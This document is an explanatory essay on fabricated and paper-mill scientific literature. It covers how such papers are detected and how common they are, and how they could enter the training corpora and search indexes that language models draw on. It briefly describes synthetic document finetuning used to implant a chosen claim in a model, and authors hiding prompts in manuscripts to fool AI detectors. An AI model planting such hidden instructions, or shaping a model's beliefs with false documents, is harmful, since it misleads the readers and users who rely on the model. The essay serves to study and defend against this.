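# How fabricated and paper-mill literature could contaminate the evidence AI models learn from

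## What counts as fabricated literature, and how models learn from documents

Fabricated scientific literature is published research with invented data, results or authors. Individual researchers produce some of it, and businesses called paper mills produce it to order. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, a growing number of papers have also cited works that do not exist. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on large collections of text that include scientific papers, and many also search the web when they answer a question. An invented finding can reach a model either way. It is less clear whether the finding then changes what the model tells people, particularly about AI safety (keeping AI systems from doing serious harm) and AI governance (the rules and institutions for controlling them).

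### What the terms cover

A fabricated paper is one whose data, results or authorship somebody invented, regardless of who or what wrote the text. *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, published by Popular Science, describes an example. In 2018 a cancer journal published a paper suggesting that a little-known molecule, SNHG1, might interact with a sequence of chemical reactions in cells. The oncologist Frank Cackowski was studying those reactions as a possible target for prostate cancer drugs. He and a colleague, Steven Zielske, ran experiments to learn more and found no link. Zielske also noticed that two graphs, supposedly for different cell lines, were identical, and the journal withdrew the paper, citing "falsified materials and/or data". The two researchers eventually found that SNHG1 does seem to play a part in prostate cancer, though not the part the paper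 described. A fabricated paper can therefore be right on some points even though the evidence it presents for them isn't real.

A paper mill is a business that produces papers to order or sells places in their author lists. The name comes from "term-paper mills", which write essays for students. Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024), in *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, describe mills that produce manuscripts in bulk from derivative, copied or fabricated text and data. Some sell a whole manuscript to an existing team, and others sell individual author positions before or after a journal accepts the paper. To work at that volume, mills have probably used templates of ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms change, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

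A hallucinated reference is a citation, produced by a language model, to a work that does not exist. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill) describes the case of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies how to spot fabricated papers. He learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited one of his publications, but he did not recognise it. The title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) he had put up in 2021. Cases where a model starts from a real paper but adds an author or rewords the title are harder to classify, and some investigators count them as hallucinated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only titles that do not exist, because misprints and badly parsed references long predate chatbots. Two counts of "hallucinated references" may therefore measure different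 things.

Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which writes guidelines for journals, reserves it for articles with "seriously flawed or erroneous content or data", as quoted in *Amending the Scientific Record* by the publisher MDPI. Journals seldom remove retracted articles. Under a typical journal policy, *Corrections and Retraction*, the original article stays on the website with a "Retracted" watermark and a link to an explanatory note.

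Retracted papers and fabricated papers are overlapping groups. Journals retract honest work that contains a fatal mistake, and they may also retract work whose results are real. COPE's 2025 guidelines list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" as grounds for retraction, along with identity theft and fictitious authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Plenty of suspect work is never retracted. Of 712 problematic genetics articles that Byrne and other researchers identified, 97% remained uncorrected, according to Popular Science.

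Grey literature consists of reports, policy drafts and working papers that organisations issue without journal peer review. Much writing on AI governance takes this form. No journal can retract it, and invented references have already appeared in government reports.

### Error, weak work and help from a machine

Most false statements in science are not fabrications. The US regulation on federally funded health research defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises institutions on how to tell honest error from misconduct. Investigators should examine the raw data and laboratory notebooks, and check whether the problem occurred once or forms a pattern. They should also consider whether a competent researcher could plausibly have made the mistake, whether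 most of the errors push the data toward the hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the record.

All of these tests need material from outside the paper, but a training corpus usually holds only the paper. In the corpus, a false number caused by a mislabelled tube looks the same as an invented one, which is one reason to be careful about blaming a model's mistakes on fraud.

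Weak research differs from fabricated research because the researchers did the work and reported what they found. But the sample was too small or the design could not support the conclusion, so the results may be just as false as invented ones.

The use of AI to write a paper doesn't show whether its data exist. Scientists use language models to correct their English, draft summaries and format references. Paper mills used to employ people with doctorates to write their papers and now also use AI, an editor-in-chief reports in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, so a paper written by a person may also be fabricated. The preprint server arXiv suspends authors for one year if they submit unchecked output from a language model, according to CERN Courier (2026). Its moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs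 arXiv's computer science section, explained in a post quoted by the AI-detection company GPTZero that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

### Four hard cases

Two leading AI conferences have taken opposite views on whether an invented reference discredits a paper that reports a real study. When GPTZero reported hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, the conference's board replied that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated". The board told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it for a formatted reference. In 2026, the program chairs of ACL, a major conference on computational linguistics, threw out more than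 100 papers they had already accepted, saying that with a fabricated citation "the integrity of the entire document and the scholarly record is compromised". The association's executive later decided that the papers must go through normal resubmission, so the same studies could still appear with a clean reference list.

These are positions on what a conference should print. Under the definition above, the study is not a fabricated paper, because its data, results and authors are real. But the reference is fabricated, and so is the support for any sentence that relies on it alone. This is also the common case. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references match no known work rose by 3.6 percentage points over their study period, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by 0.1 points.

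Purchased authorship on a real dataset is harder to classify. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) documents mills advertising author positions with a price for each, and a seller could attach a buyer's name to sound measurements. Such a paper is fabricated because its authorship is invented, but a model trained on it would learn a true claim about the world along with a false one about who did the work. A count of mill products therefore can't be used as a count of false findings. The bought name still does some damage to the evidence, because a person who had no part in the study cannot answer questions about it, and COPE treats serious doubts about accountability as grounds for retraction in their own right.

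The third case is the formulaic paper from a public health database. *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature* (Nature, July 2025) reported an analysis that traced thousands of poor-quality papers to five large open databases. The analysts thought that paper mills or people using language models might be exploiting the data. Someone could choose an exposure and a disease, run a standard regression, fill in a template, and repeat with another pair. If they tested 1,000 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would look connected by chance. Those findings would be false but not fabricated, and the papers reporting them would be weak research unless someone had sold authorship or altered the numbers. An outsider can often check for altered numbers by running the same analysis on the same public data.

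The last case is a paper on the invariant subspace problem that the AI company Anthropic released on December 2, 2026. Its model Claude wrote the paper, and computers have checked it. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. The problem asks whether, in infinitely many dimensions, every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space (a setting that keeps the ordinary notions of length and angle) must similarly map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

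The release included a formal version of the proof. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes formalising a proof as converting its reasoning into a form that computers can check automatically. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version from its source files and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which it passed. A checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so the auditors also unpacked the statement to make sure it was the right one. As a control, they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and the proof then failed, as it should.

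The theorem also contradicts two 2023 preprints, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, that each claimed to prove the opposite. A failed proof is an ordinary honest error and no sign of fabrication. The literature on this question therefore includes one correct machine-written paper and two mistaken human-written ones, and none of the three counts as fabricated.

Somebody who bought Claude's proof and signed it would be fabricating only the authorship. In *A new type of paper mill*, the mathematician Dolores-Cuenca (2026) imagines a company that generates important questions in bulk, has AI systems solve a small percentage of them, filters the proofs by computer and sells the authorship. The false author lists would corrupt hiring and grants, but the mathematics a model might learn from the papers would still be correct.

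### How a language model learns from documents

*¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Learning means changing those numbers.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus from web pages, books, computer code and papers, and a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that really does come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

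loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 4.6 if p was 0.01 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. The program then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and makes that change. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

If the retracted SNHG1 paper is in the corpus, the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the paper's sentences, whether or not anyone performed the experiment. The model may still not treat the claim as true, because learning that a certain kind of text is unreliable can also help it predict what comes next, for instance in a later article that criticises such text. The weights don't store documents separately. A model can often reproduce passages that occur many times in its corpus, but a single paper usually has only a slight effect, mixed with the effects of everything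 else on the subject.

Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers also use finetuning in experiments. In synthetic document finetuning, they generate many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, train a model on them, and then test its outputs.

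Retrieval gives a model documents without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, a search program picks out the documents in an index that seem most relevant and places their text in the prompt, the input from which the model writes its answer. An answer written without this step is called a closed-book answer. With retrieval, a single fabricated paper can make up most of the text in the prompt, even if the model never trained on it. But the index's operator can quickly delete a retracted paper, and a reader can follow the link to the source. Removing a false claim from the weights is harder because the developer has to retrain the model or finetune it against the claim, and the finetuned correction may not hold.

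### Contamination and distortion

Contamination is the presence of fabricated documents in a pretraining corpus or search index, whether or not they affect a model's answers. Distortion is the difference between the model's answers and those it would have given without the fabricated documents. If 30 out of 100 answers from a model support some claim, and 10 out of 100 do from an otherwise identical model trained on the same corpus without the fabricated papers, the distortion is 20 percentage points. If the figure is 10 for both models, the first model's corpus is contaminated but its answers are not distorted.

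Distortion is hard to measure because it requires the twin, and pretraining a large model twice is very expensive. Without the twin or a substitute, a wrong answer is weak evidence of distortion, because the model may have made the mistake on its own or learned it from a genuine paper that was wrong.

A change in wording is also a weaker result than a change in model belief. A model believes a claim, in this sense, if it both asserts the claim and uses it in related tasks, which doesn't imply consciousness. For example, a model shows belief in the SNHG1 finding if it goes beyond repeating the finding when asked and recommends experiments that make sense only if the finding is true.

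Machine-learning researchers mostly use "contamination" to mean that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. The leaked answers are usually correct, but they make the model's score overstate its ability. Fabricated literature is a different problem because the documents themselves are false or unsupported, and the worry is about what the model tells people.

### The argument in five premises

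The case for concern about AI safety and governance runs as follows.

1. Fabricated literature is common enough to matter. The relevant share is the share within a topic, which can be far from the average for science as a whole. When Zielske went through some 150 papers on SNHG1 and cancer, he concluded that a majority looked fake.
2. It reaches pretraining corpora and search indexes. Developers filter what they collect and search programs rank what they return, so publication alone does not guarantee that a model ever meets a paper.
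3. Models do not discount it. A model might give less weight to a retracted or implausible paper, as a careful reader would, or it might treat the paper like any other.
4. It can change what models treat as true. This requires distortion, and in its strong form a change in model belief, in spite of whatever genuine papers say on the same subject.
5. The change reaches questions about AI safety and governance. A false belief about a cancer gene could leave a model's advice on AI regulation exactly as it was, so this premise needs evidence of its own.

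The conclusion that fabricated literature distorts what models say about AI safety and governance depends on all five premises, so the argument is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The premises are not independent, though, and whether they hold can depend on how a model encounters a paper. For example, models might discount a retracted paper when they retrieve it with its watermark, but not when they train on a copy without one.

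## How fabricated papers are detected

Readers can seldom tell from a paper alone whether anyone did the experiment it describes, so investigators look for signs of haste. Because mills work in bulk, they reuse sentences and images, advertise authorships and submit manuscripts from their own email accounts. Each detection method looks for one of these shortcuts, and mostly stops working once mills find an easy way to hide it. The first premise of the argument is how common fabrication is, and any estimate of that can only be as good as the detection method behind it.

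### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of fabricated papers that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves alone. Researchers measure both on papers whose status they think they already know. An editor with a flagged manuscript on the desk needs to know something else, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged papers that really are fabricated:

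predictive value = fabricated papers flagged ÷ all papers flagged

This number depends on what share of the screened papers is fabricated. Suppose an editor runs a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 papers.

| Share truly fabricated | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 180 of 670, about 27% |
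| 15% | 1,350 of 1,500 | 425 of 8,500 | 1,350 of 1,775, about 76% |

At a journal where 2% of papers are fabricated, the detector flags 6.7% of all papers, and almost three in four of those flags are wrong. The number of flags is therefore a poor estimate of the number of fabricated papers.

When fabrication is rare, a small difference in a classifier's specificity can greatly change the share of its flags that are correct. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes a classifier with a sensitivity of 87% on two separate test sets, but a specificity of 96% on one and 99% on the other. The developers calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 70% of flags would be correct at the lower specificity. At the higher specificity, about 91% would be correct.

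### Odd wording and text classifiers

Some fabricated papers use bizarre phrases in place of standard terms. Horizons gives the example of "unrefined information" for "raw data". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov named these "tortured phrases" in 2021. They typically come from software that swaps words for synonyms so that a plagiarism checker will not match a copied passage with its source. The software does not recognize fixed technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" can become "counterfeit consciousness".

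Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener, a public website, searches the literature for a list of such phrases and flags the papers that contain them for people to read and assess. Nobody in the field would choose these words, so several in one paper are strong evidence that somebody disguised copied text, though a clumsy translation can also produce one or two. The screener can only find phrases that somebody has already noticed, and a better paraphrasing tool doesn't produce such phrases.

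Text classifiers rely on subtler habits of wording. In the workshop paper *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025) compared retracted papers from the Retraction Watch database with unretracted papers from the same years and fields. The retracted papers were more repetitive. On average, the number of different nouns in a retracted paper was 57% of its total nouns, compared with 68% in the unretracted papers. The retracted papers also overused vague adverbs such as "vigorously" and used fewer cautious words such as "likely".

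The researchers then tested two ways of turning such differences into a detector. One is a mixture model, which treats a collection of texts as a blend of two styles:

D(x) = (1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)

P(x) is the probability of a text x if its words occur as often as they do in the comparison papers, and Q(x) is the same probability for the retracted papers. α is the share of the collection written in the style of the retracted papers, and the program finds the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable. Suppose "vigorously" appears in 1% of ordinary texts, 5% of mill texts and 2% of a new collection. That word alone would suggest that α is a quarter. The model combines evidence from many words and can estimate α without classifying any particular paper as fake or genuine.

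The other detector is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Bless and colleagues took existing transformers, trained on large amounts of text, and finetuned them to sort individual papers into the two groups. They scored the results with F1, an average of sensitivity and predictive value that is low if either is low. The best transformer reached an F1 of 0.93 on paper-mill articles. The mixture model, which they adapted to judge single papers, reached 0.85.

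Half the papers in these tests came from mills, which makes the predictive value look better than it would be in practice. On such a test, a detector with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity would score an F1 of 0.93. In a literature where 2% of papers are fabricated, only about 21% of its flags would be correct.

Both detectors did worse on papers that journals had retracted for falsified or fabricated data, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.73. Bless and colleagues suggest that this kind of fraud occurs in the results and may not affect the prose. A text classifier would probably miss a paper whose measurements were invented but written up in an ordinary way, so these tools are better at finding paper-mill products than fabricated papers in general.

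The team also ran the detectors on about 390,000 abstracts published between 1980 and 2024. The share of papers that the best transformer assigned to mills rose and fell with the rate of confirmed mill retractions, with a correlation of 0.79. For falsified data, the correlation was −0.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.79 correlation is decent evidence that the classifier tracks a trend, although any two quantities that both grow over several decades will correlate. It is not evidence that the classifier's estimate of the share is accurate. The methods estimated that 10–15% of papers involved misconduct, but the mixture model also reported a share of up to 15% in tests on text that contained no retracted material. Bless and colleagues caution against taking the estimates at face value.

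A classifier can also learn any other difference between its two sets of training papers. Bless and colleagues chose highly cited papers for comparison because fewer of those should be fraudulent, so their detectors may partly have learned to recognize the writing style of successful papers. The researchers warn of bias against people who are not native English speakers and against honest authors who use cheap translation or rewriting services.

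The cancer classifier raises the same worry about Chinese authors. Its developers trained it on comparison papers mostly from Nordic countries, Taiwan and four leading journals, with only 5% from Chinese institutions. The mill papers it missed are weak evidence that it doesn't over-flag Chinese papers, though the developers find them partly reassuring. Chinese papers made up 90% of those misses but only 47% of all the test papers. However, half the test papers were comparison papers, mostly from outside China, so China's share of the mill papers was probably around 90% too. The classifier would then miss about the same share of Chinese papers if nationality made no difference. And with so few ordinary Chinese papers in the comparison group, the tests can't measure how often the classifier would wrongly flag one.

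### Images, materials and numbers

Biologists often present their results as a western blot, a picture in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. Different experiments will not give identical bands, so a blot that appears in two unrelated papers is false in at least one of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) reports that the Journal of Cellular Biochemistry retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats because its images also appeared in articles by other groups. The images appeared in 23 unrelated papers, and René Aquarius posted a compilation of the matching blots on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published work.

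Software can search for such matches even after somebody has rotated, cropped or recoloured a picture. A person then decides whether the match has an innocent explanation, such as an author pasting in the wrong file. Duplication is much older than the current wave of mill papers. Richardson and others, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2025, cite an analysis of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014 in which 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images. A search for duplicates will fail if a mill generates a new picture for each paper, although readers may notice if the picture is absurd. According to Horizons, in November 2025 the journal Scientific Reports published an article on autism with an AI-generated infographic that contained the words "Medical frymbial" and human legs poking through solid objects. Readers soon spotted it, but apparently nobody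 had noticed before publication.

Specialists can also check whether the materials in a paper could have done what the authors report. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026) reports that when the cancer biologist Jennifer Byrne looked at a retracted liver cancer paper, she immediately noticed its main cell line, SMMC-7721, which is widely known to be faulty. Genetics papers print the short DNA sequences they used, and anyone can look up whether a sequence matches the intended gene. Honest laboratories make these mistakes too. Still, the cancer classifier, which saw only titles and abstracts, flagged about 72% of 873 papers that earlier investigators had listed for wrong sequences or cell lines, so the two methods often identify the same papers from different evidence.

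Reported numbers can also be impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a check for this called GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that the mean was 3.52. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 98 gives a mean of 3.50 and 99 gives 3.54, so no set of 28 answers can have a mean of 3.52.

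The author might still be honest. If one person skipped the question, 27 answers with a total of 95 give a mean of 3.52, and the only error is the lack of a footnote reporting the missing answer. GRIM works only on small samples of whole-number data, because with 100 or more people every mean with two decimal places is possible. GRIM also can't detect fabrication when someone invents the individual answers and calculates the mean from them.

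For that reason many editors want to see the raw data. In their PLOS Medicine editorial *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) call data transparency a "frontline defense" against fraud. But open datasets can also help fabricators. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* points out that an AI system trained on them can generate data that meet the expected statistical standards but correspond to no experiment. Sharing data makes a lazy fabricator's job harder, but it does much less against one with a good data generator unless someone can trace the data back to real patients, samples or instruments.

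### Citation and co-author networks

A paper mill can polish its text and images, but its sales still leave traces in citation and co-authorship patterns. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleagues looked for these traces in 33,159 articles that 20 high-impact cancer journals published between 2012 and 2023. They posted the study as a preprint on bioRxiv and published it in PNAS in October 2026.

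They used the cancer classifier, which Barnett had helped to develop. It flagged 4,085 of the articles, or 12.3%, including at least one in every journal except Nature Cancer, according to 许's *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (2026). Flagged articles received 50–100% more citations than unflagged ones within one to three years of publication, yet fewer people read them or opened them online, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026). The flagged articles also mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged articles.

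Barnett suggests that mills cite their own earlier papers, so a customer buys citations along with the paper. This would also benefit the journals, whose standing depends on how often other papers cite them. The team estimated that mill papers raised the two-year citation rate of the Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research by 10–21% a year. The journal's publisher, BMC, said it was reviewing the findings.

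Adam Day, founder of Clear Skies, which develops tools for spotting fake papers, objected that the classifier is known to flag genuine papers and that nobody knows how much this affected the result. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 are probably genuine but that the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to stand. His reply works if the mistakes are random, because genuine papers in the flagged group would then reduce the difference between the two groups. A large sample doesn't help if the mistakes are systematic. For instance, the classifier might tend to flag genuine papers on fashionable molecules, which attract many citations and naturally cite one another. The readership figures count against this explanation, since a fashionable paper ought to have more readers as well as more citations. They make manipulation the more likely explanation, and QUT's press release, *Suspicious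 citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), also uses the phrase "likely manipulation".

Unusual citations don't show who arranged them. The Scientist describes a set of fake preprints plagiarised from real articles and posted under invented names. They seemed designed to increase certain researchers' citation counts, but those who benefited most denied any involvement. A mill could also make its citations harder to detect by spreading them over many unrelated papers.

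Co-author lists can also be suspicious. For Better Science (2026) quotes a study that linked advertisements for authorship to 1,720 papers in the conference proceedings of IEEE, a large publisher in engineering and computer science. The papers had unusually varied affiliations, and a disproportionate number had exactly six authors. Selling a fixed number of author places would produce that pattern, but some real collaborations might too, so the advertisements are much stronger evidence than the author counts.

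Editors' records provide another check. The PNAS paper by Richardson and others examined the 18,329 editors who had accepted articles for the journal PLOS ONE. According to Science Chronicle (2025), 22 of them had accepted later-retracted articles significantly more often than chance would explain, and the number rose to 33 when the researchers also counted articles that PubPeer users had criticised for misconduct. With this many editors, the usual 5% threshold would flag about 900 by chance, so the test has to be far stricter. Even then, a high rate could mean an editor was corrupt, careless or the target of a mill.

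### Reference lookup

Hallucinated references are the easiest sign of fabrication to check, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. A program extracts each reference from a paper and searches for it in bibliographic databases. Real references often contain abbreviated titles, wrong years and misspelled names, which makes them harder to match.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to The Lancet. They used AI to separate fabricated references from formatting differences, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). According to an account that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, the team then searched for the remaining suspicious references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if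 none of the four had it. If a database had the work under a different identifier, they counted the reference as an ordinary error.

Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the audit, which had to verify more than 97 million references. If the program had wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, while the finished audit listed only 2,564 affected papers. The team therefore had independent human reviewers validate the results, and Topaz puts the final system's accuracy at 91%.

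A database search can expose fabricated references even when they look plausible. In one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and all 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. An expert might have believed them, but a database search found none of them. Some of the fabrications also suggested that paper mills were involved. The same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

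A mill can evade reference lookup by running the same search and citing only works that exist. Lookup will pass these references even if they are irrelevant or contradict the paper's claims. It also gives more false alarms on literature that the databases cover poorly. This includes much grey literature, so a missing database entry is weaker evidence against a policy report than against a medical article.

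### Detectors of AI-written text

One common type of AI-text detector feeds a passage to a language model and calculates the average loss, the penalty for failing to predict each word. Language models tend to produce probable words, so a low loss suggests that a model wrote the passage. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine text. Other researchers had used the mixture model in the workshop study to estimate how much of a collection of text had been altered by language models, before Bless and colleagues adapted it to misconduct.

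A writer can raise the loss by editing the text or asking the model for a less predictable style. Honest people's text can have a low loss because they write plainly in a second language, or because methods sections are formulaic. Authors sometimes leave stronger evidence by pasting in a chatbot's stock phrases along with its answer, and Retraction Watch keeps a list of such papers. But evidence about who wrote the words doesn't settle whether the data are real.

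Fluent generated text makes detection methods that rely on wording less effective. When a mill has a language model rewrite a copied passage, the technical terms stay correct, so no tortured phrases appear. The mill can also request a different version for each customer, which removes the repeated templates that classifiers learned from older retractions. New training data arrive slowly because journals have to retract the new papers first. In the workshop study's data, the median delay between publication and retraction was 475 days, and a fifth of retractions took more than about three and a half years.

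A fall in flagged papers is therefore hard to interpret. The share of cancer papers that the classifier flagged levelled off after 2022. Its developers offer three possible reasons: publishers may have begun to succeed against paper mills, mills may have used AI to switch to new templates, or PubMed may not have listed all the recent papers yet. The classifier's output can't show whether fabricated papers have become rarer or better hidden. Checks on citations, authorship sales and laboratory materials should remain more reliable, since better prose doesn't change any of those.

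### From a flag to a finding

A text classifier's flag means that a paper resembles papers that journals have retracted. The developers of the cancer classifier list several ways a genuine paper could be flagged, apart from plain error. A mill may have copied the paper, which then looks like the mill's output, or an honest researcher may have taken a mill paper as inspiration. The labels in the training data are uncertain too. Retraction Watch's staff assign the "paper mill" tag by interpreting publishers' notices, and publishers differ in how they investigate and explain retractions.

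A paper flagged by two different methods is more likely to be fabricated than a paper flagged by only one. In the example with 2% fabrication, a second detector with the same error rates would flag about 162 of the 180 fabricated papers that the first one flagged, and about 25 of the 490 genuine ones. The predictive value would rise from 27% to 87%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag genuine papers because of second-language English, the second flag adds much less.

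Even good evidence about where a paper came from may not be enough to retract it. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner studied Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest paper mills, which creates email accounts to submit papers on its customers' behalf. They identified more than 60 suspicious email domains, searched for them in the full text of papers in the database Scopus, and found 1,517 papers in 380 journals. They examined 77 of these papers, all from Springer journals. For 20 of the 77 (26%), the email address was a warning sign, but the journal did not have sufficient grounds for retraction under COPE's guidelines.

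David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper over a fabricated reference depends on how much the reference supports the study's results. Topaz agrees, and thinks a correction may be more proportionate when one or two incidental references are fabricated, as in 91% of the affected papers in the audit. A chatbot once added a non-existent reference to a commentary Topaz was polishing, and the reference went unnoticed through several rounds of checking until a journal editor queried it.

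False flags mostly harm authors. A delay or rejection can matter a good deal to someone who needs the paper for a degree or a job, and an accusation can do lasting damage even if it turns out to be wrong. Bless and colleagues say that people should use their method only for statements about collections and trends, never to accuse individuals. Three journals are testing the cancer classifier on new submissions. They don't tell authors about flags, because mills could use the information to adapt their templates. The secrecy makes sense, but it also prevents honest authors from challenging a mistaken flag. The journals require a person to make the final decision and never reject a manuscript on the classifier's output alone.

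Investigating false flags takes editors' time, and missed fakes harm readers. The right balance depends on how the flags are used. An editor who can investigate each flag may accept many false ones, while a developer who automatically deletes flagged papers from a training corpus would lose genuine research that no one had checked.

### Publishers' screening and the critics

Publishers say they now screen manuscripts heavily before publication. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, told Horizons that every manuscript goes through several checks before it reaches the responsible editor. These checks look for language-model text, plagiarism, suspicious paraphrases, manipulated images, off-topic references and hidden prompts, which are instructions that authors plant in a manuscript to fool AI detectors. Frontiers employs 66 people in its research integrity unit, which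 rejects about 40,000 manuscripts a year, more than a quarter of all submissions. Wiley said its new tool flags up to one submission in seven, according to GIJN. Because mills often send the same manuscript to several journals at once, publishers have also begun to share information about suspicious submissions through the STM Integrity Hub.

Individual editors also run their own checks. A lead editor of the Review of International Political Economy told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, then checks those by hand.

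These figures measure how many manuscripts publishers reject, not how accurately they detect fakes. Springer Nature keeps the details of its tools confidential so that fraudsters can't learn from them, but this also prevents outsiders from estimating the tools' sensitivity and specificity. A publisher that rejects 40,000 manuscripts might be stopping most of the fakes or a small fraction of them, and some of the rejected manuscripts may be honest work.

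Anna Abalkina, who studies academic corruption at the Free University of Berlin, told Horizons that publishers retract papers quickly when a case attracts publicity but seldom otherwise, and that commercial publishers have "little incentive to really fight paper mills". Barnett, in *Scientific fraud is rising, and automated systems won’t stop it*, argues against relying on automation when AI can generate plausible data and the growing number of papers has overstretched peer review, and calls for research detectives. Scientists now do much of this detective work unpaid in their spare time.

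## How much of the scientific and technical literature is fabricated

Nobody knows what share of published research is fabricated, but people cite four different figures as if each were that share. Journals have retracted about 0.12% of articles published since 2000. In a very large study of cancer research, a detector flagged 9.9% of papers. Correcting for the detector's mistakes gives an estimate of the share of cancer papers that are fabricated, which could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Finally, at least 0.4% of new biomedical papers in early 2026 contained a hallucinated reference.

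These numbers differ mostly because they measure different things. Retraction counts cover papers that a publisher investigated and acted on, while flagged papers only resemble known fakes. Papers with hallucinated references often report real studies, so they don't all belong in the count of fabricated papers.

### Retracted papers

Retractions are the easiest to count. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that publishers had retracted more than 49,000 of the nearly 42 million articles published between 2000 and 2024 in journals in the Web of Science index, or 11.8 per 10,000. For articles published in 2022, the rate was 42.6 per 10,000. Rates for later years are lower, but investigations take time, and Zhou and colleagues think the recent figures are too low.

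A retraction rate also depends on how hard publishers look for problems. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found that Elsevier had retracted 4 of every 10,000 publications and Hindawi 320. Hindawi's rate is so high mainly because Wiley bought the company in January 2023, investigated its journals and, over two years, retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers that had until then counted as sound.

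The current retraction rate is roughly two per 1,000 papers a year. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retracted papers, also says this rate measures "cleanup" rather than the amount of bad research still in circulation, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026).

Some retracted papers are not fabricated. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributed over 80% of retractions to misconduct, but misconduct includes plagiarism and rigged peer review as well as invented data. Publishers rarely reverse a retraction, and Oppenlaender found only 98 reinstatements.

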